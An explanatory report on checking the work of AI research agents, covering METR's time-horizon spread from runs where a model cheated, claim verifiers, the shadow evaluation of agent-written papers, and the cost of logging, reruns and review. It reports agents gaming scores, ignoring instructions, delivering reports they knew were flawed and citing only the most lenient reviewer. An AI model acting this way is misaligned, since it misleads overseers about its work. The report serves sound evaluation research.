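People can also agree on the facts in a full trace and still calculate very different results from them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. Its June 2026 estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol runs from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counts runs in which the model cheated.

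Counting a cheating run as a failure lowers the estimate even though the model might have been able to solve the task honestly, while counting it as a success raises the estimate by crediting the model with an ability it did not demonstrate. More detailed logs can help identify the cheating runs and let a reader calculate the result both ways, but they can't settle which is right because the two results measure different things. Replication can't settle it either, because if the model cheats at the same rate in new runs, the gap between the two results will be the same.

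The evaluator can avoid choosing a convenient answer by fixing the scoring rule before seeing the results. But when the choice of rule changes the result more than twentyfold, readers still need to see the figures under both rules. An evidence link from "270 hours" to a complete set of runs would be accurate, but it would hide the most important fact about the estimate, which is how much it depends on the scoring rule.

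### Conclusions stronger than the results

The remaining errors are in the text that describes the results. ScientistOne's Claim Verifier can catch a paper that claims "sub-millisecond latency" when its results table gives 7.9 milliseconds, but it misses vague praise such as "near-optimal".

Results from Meng and colleagues' audit show how a claim could mislead even when its evidence is correct. ScientistOne's best program for scheduling database transactions scored 3,906, where higher is better, and the human solution scored 2,725. A paper with these two numbers could call its schedule "near-optimal", and both numbers would match their sources. But AI-Researcher reached 4,311 on the same task, so the best known schedule was about 10% better. To support the claim, the paper would need a proven upper limit on the score, or at least a comparison with the strongest known solution, and a fuller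 record of ScientistOne's own work would provide neither.

Differences in wording may explain why an automated reviewer scored ScientistOne's three papers on the load-balancing task 1, 3 and 8 out of 10. According to Meng and colleagues, the rejected papers made claims that the verifier did not fully cover, while accepted ones made more careful claims from the same data. With only three papers per task, other differences between them could matter just as much, and the reviewer was itself a language model. Its ratings still suggest that good writing hides weak research. For all five systems in the audit, clarity was the highest-rated quality, at 2.5 to 3.1 out of 4, and soundness was among the lowest, at 1.1 to 2.3.

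One of the reviewer's most frequent complaints was that papers did not compare their methods with published ones. Omissions like this are hard to detect with any system of links, because a comparison the agent never made has no sentence, number or log entry. A plan that lists the required comparisons would make the gap visible. Without one, the reader has to know the field well enough to notice it.

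Claims that extend a result too far are easier to catch because the report contradicts its evidence. One of Waks and Glocker's faulty packages contained a claim that its findings applied beyond the original setting, and 17 of the 18 reviewing models flagged it.

An agent can also conclude too much from finding no effect. Suppose a change improves the classifier by one point, and the agent compares three runs of the old version with three of the new. With a standard deviation of one point, the test is underpowered: it has only about a one-in-four chance of finding a statistically significant difference. If the agent finds none and writes "the change has no effect", the conclusion is false even if all six scores are correct. The log contains the number of runs, so a reader who knows to calculate the power can discover the mistake, and a replication with more runs would correct it.

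### Competent engineering and rejected papers

Underpowered negative results were among the main faults of the two agent-written papers evaluated in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. The evaluators gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for model calls, additional GPU credit, its own computer and web access. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The evaluators call this a shadow evaluation because the agent works on the same question as the researchers without seeing their findings.

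The agents did all the engineering without human help. They proposed directions close to those of the original authors, then rejected them after testing them on small datasets they had put together by hand or generated artificially. The reviewers scored the papers 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They criticised the choice of data and experiments and found that the conclusions did not follow from the evidence.

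One reviewer, David Africa, thought the results came from choices made after the fact. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* quotes him as calling the experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand". He also found that the writing's many qualifications often obscured what the agent had done. Checking every number in such a paper against its log would not show whether the experiment was worth running.

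The logs helped the evaluators explain the failures. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction after that. Both spent less than half their budget for model calls, although they could monitor their spending and were encouraged to use the rest. They also ignored instructions about how long to explore, how often to get reviews and how long the paper could be. The finished papers would not have shown most of this, but the reviewers didn't need to know how the agents had spent their time to see that the research was weak.

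Agents can also find an error without correcting it. The agents sent their drafts to a reviewing subagent and to outside review tools, which raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. Over dozens of rounds of revision, the agents' self-review never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing findings instead of designing better experiments. R&D World reports that they also gave too much weight to the most lenient tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts, and cited it in their final reports. This is again post-hoc selection, but of reviews instead of runs. Fei and colleagues also observed agents that identified serious flaws in their own work and delivered the reports anyway.

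Expert judgement found what the other checks would have missed, but it is not always reliable. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review some of the same papers. They disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. A study's original authors know its question far better than most conference reviewers do, but those in this evaluation also knew that an agent had written the paper and may have preferred their own approach. The evaluators acknowledge both problems but think the papers were too poor for bias to explain the verdicts. The reviewers rated their certainty at 4 and 5 out of 5.

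Outsiders can check only part of this. The evaluators released the material for one paper, but withheld the agent's paper and detailed logs for the other because the original study was not yet public. Two papers are also a very small sample. Another run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own coding program, produced nearly all the same failures, so they don't seem to be specific to one model or set of tools.

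Newer agents complete more of the work on their own. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, agents' success rate at the company rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These are the company's own measurements, and the rates vary by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models. Such tasks resemble the engineering that the agents in the shadow evaluation had already managed. They don't test whether an agent can choose an experiment that would answer its question, or recognise when an experiment it ran hasn't answered it.

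## What provenance requirements cost in time, computation and review

Complete records can't supply that judgement, so how much checking is worthwhile depends partly on the burden it adds. The five burdens are saving the records, comparing claims with them, rerunning code, having people review the work, and holding back true claims that lack proof. Developers seldom publish figures for these. Ding and colleagues treat missing cost accounts as a reporting gap and cite audits showing that evaluations of agents often omit costs. Anyone comparing the five burdens therefore has to estimate some of them from what the systems do.

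### Saving the records

In the classifier example, keeping records adds little time or storage to the training. Suppose each run takes three hours on one graphics processor, and a tool like K-Veritas reads processor and memory use every second. That gives 10,800 readings per run, or about 2 megabytes at 200 bytes each. Hashing 5 gigabytes of data at 500 megabytes a second takes ten seconds, about 0.1% of the run.

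Recording delays matter more for an agent that makes many short tool calls, because the recorder should write each entry before the action takes effect. If each entry takes 50 milliseconds, 10,000 calls add about eight minutes. These figures are assumptions, and a slow signing service or a busy database could make the delay much longer.

An agent's conversations can also take up space. DiscoveryAgent saves its full state after every query, including the director agent's conversation. *DiscoveryAgent* reports 160 queries in its economics study, ten in the first round and 25 in each of six more. If every checkpoint repeats all the earlier exchanges from its round, the checkpoints together hold about 2,000 exchanges, counting repeats. The system reduces this total by shortening long conversations, and text usually takes up far less space than saved model weights and dataset versions.

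Records can also save computation. After the test-data leak, DiscoveryAgent's developers resumed from the end of Round 5 instead of starting again. In the audit by Meng and colleagues, 16 of the 75 papers needed at least one new attempt after a technical failure, and each new attempt began from scratch. Checkpoints could have preserved some of the work from the failed attempts.

### Comparing claims with records

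Judging from ScientistOne's design, checking links during writing takes about 25 language model calls per paper, or more if the paper cites some works several times. The Critic and Resolve steps each make one call per round, for at most two rounds. A model judges each citation against the abstract of the cited work, and the average paper cites 18 works. The total also includes the final rewriting pass. Ordinary code compares the numbers, about 43 per paper, with their sources without calling a model.

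The checks are probably a small part of ScientistOne's total computation. In its standard configuration, the system reads up to 100 papers on a topic and evaluates up to 100 versions of its program, and an agent may need several calls to write each version. Meng and colleagues don't report tokens or money for any stage, so the checks' exact share is unknown.

Auditing finished papers takes more work per claim. In the same team's audit, five model judges read each of the 75 solutions for rule violations, a total of 375 readings for one of the four checks. Another check looked up 1,115 references. People then reviewed the failures the models and programs had flagged.

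Well-organised records may make later audits cheaper. In the experiment with corrupted claims, two weaker auditing models did nearly as well as GPT-5.6 Sol when they had DiscoveryAgent's records, but fell further behind with the records of Kosmos and the general coding agent. If the weaker models also cost less to run, the savings on each audit would offset part of the cost of organising the records. The three systems did different work, though, so their records may not be the only reason the gap varied.

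### Rerunning all, some or one of 20 runs

Suppose again that run 14, which scored 87.3%, was one of 20 runs, and that each run took three GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for an hour). Repeating all 20 takes 60 GPU-hours. Repeating only run 14 takes 3 GPU-hours and shows whether the score can be reproduced. Running the same method with five new seeds takes 15 GPU-hours and shows whether run 14 scored unusually high by chance. Finding out whether the method outperforms the competing one takes about 13 runs of each, or 78 GPU-hours, which is more than the agent's original 20 runs took.

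An auditor who doubts the log itself can repeat a random sample of runs. Call a run bad if its recorded score does not come back. If b of N runs are bad and the auditor repeats k of them, the chance of catching at least one is

P = 1 − C(N − b, k) / C(N, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With two bad runs among 20 and five repeats, this gives

P = 1 − C(18, 5) / C(20, 5) = 1 − 8,568 / 15,504 ≈ 0.45

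| Runs repeated | GPU-hours | Chance of a catch if one run is bad | If two are bad | If five are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5% | 10% | 25% |
| 3 | 9 | 15% | 28% | 60% |
| 5 | 15 | 25% | 45% | 81% |
| 10 | 30 | 50% | 76% | 98% |
| 15 | 45 | 75% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 20 | 60 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Sampling is good at finding widespread problems but can easily miss a single bad run. If the paper depends mainly on one run, the auditor should always repeat that one. Repeating run 14 and four random others also takes 15 GPU-hours. If every run is equally likely to be bad, the chance of catching at least one of two bad runs is still 45%, and the headline score is always checked. The auditor should draw the other four only after receiving the records, so that the agent can't prepare those runs in advance.

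Reruns take far more computation in some fields than in others. Meng and colleagues could score each solution five times because their tasks have fast evaluators. They also entered ScientistOne in Parameter Golf, a competition to train the best small language model in under ten minutes on eight GPUs. One run there takes at most 1.3 GPU-hours, so five runs with different seeds take less than 7.

Large projects usually have to choose which results to rerun. In an astronomy study, DiscoveryAgent and an astronomer trained 190 model configurations to estimate how far away galaxies are. For the final test, the team retrained two of the best on a new sample from the same surveys. About 27% of the test galaxies had also appeared in the original training or validation data, but leaving them out did not change the ranking of the models. The retraining tested the models the paper recommends with a small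 part of the original computation, but it did not test whether the records of the other 188 were correct.

### Whether checking lowers performance

Meng and colleagues conclude from ScientistOne's scores that "verifiability does not sacrifice performance". They compare each system's best of three runs with a published human result.

| Task | Human | Best of the four rivals | ScientistOne |
|---|---|---|---|
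| Placing language models on processors (higher is better) | 21.89 | 26.26, three systems | 26.26 |
| Cloud networking (lower is better) | 626.24 | 620.09, DeepScientist | 618.08 |
| Load balancing (higher is better) | 0.1265 | 0.1449, AI-Researcher | 0.1459 |
| Arranging table data (higher is better) | 0.6920 | 0.7320, The AI Scientist, version 2 | 0.7222 |
| Scheduling transactions (higher is better) | 2,724.8 | 4,311, AI-Researcher | 3,906 |

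ScientistOne beat the human result on all five tasks. It outperformed the other systems on two tasks and tied for first on one, but two systems beat it at arranging table data and three beat it at scheduling transactions, where it finished about 9% behind the leader. The paper states that every system matched or beat the human result on every task, but its table contradicts this for cloud networking, where AI-Researcher's solution cost 734 and AutoResearchClaw's cost 690, both more than the human solution's 626.

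These scores are weak evidence of how burdensome it is to check claims. The Claim Verifier runs after the search for a solution has ended, so switching it off would leave the scores unchanged. Meng and colleagues did not run ScientistOne without it, and doing so would mainly show how it affects the papers. One earlier check can lower a score because the system discards solutions that it flags for breaking the task's rules, but the higher score would not have been a legitimate result.

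Checking could reduce performance if it used part of a fixed budget. On transaction scheduling, ScientistOne's best score was 4,082 when it explored 50 candidate solutions and 3,636 when it explored 25, so checking that used half of a 50-candidate budget would lower the score by about 11%. Halving the search made almost no difference on cloud networking or on placing language models. These figures are rough, because each comes from a single run, and three runs of the standard configuration ranged from 3,636 to 3,906. The model calls for checking also seem to use far less than half the budget.

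ScientistOne's low scheduling score is probably due more to limited search than to its attention to evidence. When the team doubled the evaluations from 100 to 200, one run reached 4,348, slightly above AI-Researcher's 4,311. However, 4,348 was the best score found anywhere in the search, not the score of a solution the system selected.

More search can also create more work for reviewers, who have to find and reject invalid solutions. On a task that involved arranging table data, almost none of the candidates gamed the score with 100 evaluations, but about half did with 200 and about 70% did with 500. The team removed these by hand. The best legitimate score barely changed with the larger budgets, going from 0.730 with 100 evaluations to 0.726 with 200 and 0.732 with 500.

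### What people have to read

Mitchener and colleagues report that an average Kosmos run executes 42,000 lines of code. At an assumed 400 lines an hour, a person would need 105 hours to read them, or more than two and a half working weeks. They would also have to read the papers cited in the run's report and decide whether the report's conclusions follow, so the review could easily take longer than the run.

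Auditing models do most of the searching for reviewers. They can find the right notebook or log entry, so a person needs to read only a few lines to confirm a number. Even with this help, a short review is not yet enough. In the one-hour human study, reviewers with an audit agent found only about a tenth of the planted errors.

False alarms reduce the time an auditor saves. At the rates Luo and colleagues measured, an auditor checking 1,000 projects, 100 of them flawed, would flag 348 and catch 78 of the flawed ones. If a person spends half an hour on each flagged project, the review takes 174 hours, or about 2.2 hours for each flawed project found. Reviewing all 1,000 projects at the same rate would take 500 hours. The auditor therefore cuts review time by about two-thirds, but no one reviews the 22 flawed projects it misses.

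Repeating a model's judgement can show which cases a person should check. To score the human study, DiscoveryAgent's developers had GPT-5.6 Sol match the reviewers' 54 findings to the planted errors five times. The five attempts agreed on 53 findings. A person then had to settle only two, the one on which the attempts differed and another on which they contradicted an earlier matching. This saves a lot of work on a narrow task with a fixed list of answers. On open questions, a model can give the same wrong answer every time, so agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right.

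Asking for human decisions less often also reduces the load. In the economics study, which ran in seven rounds, an economist chose the direction between rounds instead of approving each of the 160 queries. The astronomer who worked with DiscoveryAgent credited this arrangement with reducing "approval fatigue". But a mistake early in a round can affect up to 24 more queries before anyone checks the work.

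Reading the code also takes less expertise than judging the research. The economist had to keep correcting DiscoveryAgent because it drifted from describing insurance costs to making claims about what caused them. An auditor with less expertise could have checked the code, but the work would still have needed someone who recognised the difference between description and causal claims.

### True claims that fail the check

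A strict rule can reject more sound claims than unsupported ones. If a journal deleted every number that Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker did not certify, it would remove 22 to 33 unsupported numbers and 44 to 55 sound ones from every 100 in agents' papers.

A rule that releases only claims with confirmed support holds back far fewer claims when records are better. In the audit by Wang and colleagues, it would have held back 8% of XCIENTIST's claims, compared with 48% of The AI Scientist's, 51% of EvoScientist's and 64% of InternAgent-1.5's. Most of the withheld claims later turned out to have support, so much of the loss would have come from poor record-keeping rather than bad science.

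ScientistOne's check on numbers allows a 5% tolerance and rejected fewer than 2% of the numbers it checked. A stricter tolerance would catch more wrong numbers but also reject more sound ones, such as values the agent had rounded or calculated from two log entries.

The loss also depends on what happens to a claim that fails. Deleting it removes whatever truth it contained, while printing it with the label "source not found" keeps the information and warns the reader to be careful. A publication rule could therefore require corrections for confirmed mismatches and labels for claims that nobody could verify. If most sentences carry labels, however, readers will start to ignore them. For a result that will guide a medical treatment or an expensive experiment, holding back the claim until someone finds the evidence is usually worth the delay.

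Strict rules may also change what agents choose to write. An agent can easily link an accuracy score to a log line, but not an explanation of why a method works. If the rules remove every unlinked claim, the safest paper to write is a list of measurements. None of these studies measured whether agents respond this way.

### When to pay for a full check

Suppose a laboratory's agents complete 100 projects like the classifier example, and the laboratory later relies on the results of ten. The following table compares the GPU-hours that five checking policies need for reruns.

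| Policy | GPU-hours | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log every run and repeat none | 0 | Numbers from the wrong run, and recorded runs that the paper omits | Scores that do not come back |
| Log every run and repeat each headline run | 300 | Headline scores that do not come back | Bad runs elsewhere |
| Log every run and repeat each headline run with four random others | 1,500 | The same, and in 45% of projects with two bad runs, at least one of them | Many isolated bad runs |
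| Log and repeat every run | 6,000 | Every score that does not come back | Bugs and data leaks that each rerun repeats |
| Log every run, and for the ten results in use, repeat all runs, add five fresh seeds and have an expert review the work | 750 | Lucky headline scores, scores that do not come back and some faulty reasoning, in those ten projects | Errors in the other 90 projects |

Logging everything takes the fewest resources of any policy in the table, and the other four depend on it. A laboratory can postpone a rerun until it knows that the result matters, but it can't recreate a run's log after the agent has deleted its files. Among the policies that add reruns, repeating every headline run takes the fewest resources, and it suits laboratories that can't predict which results they will use. The full check of ten projects takes two and a half times as much computation, plus the expert's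 time, but it covers far more kinds of error in projects where an error would do harm.

The functional genomics study in *DiscoveryAgent* shows what a full check can add to a rerun. DiscoveryAgent had found that "relay genes", which respond to many genes and also influence many, were more often linked to autoimmune disease, with an odds ratio of 2.91. The finding held when the team repeated the analysis with fixed lists of disease genes, which gave a ratio of 2.44. A second finding, that relay genes make good drug targets, weakened when the team allowed for the fact that scientists have studied some genes much more thoroughly than others. Only the link to small-molecule drugs remained, whereas rerunning the original code would have reproduced the broader result.

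Checking only the results that someone relies on works less well when the agent is the first to rely on them. DiscoveryAgent adds each round's findings to a memory report, which its agents receive at the start of the next round. It also switches off its automated reviewer during exploratory rounds to save effort. An early mistake can therefore shape several later experiments before any person decides to use the result. Such a system should check a finding before adding it to the memory, at least when later rounds will depend on it.
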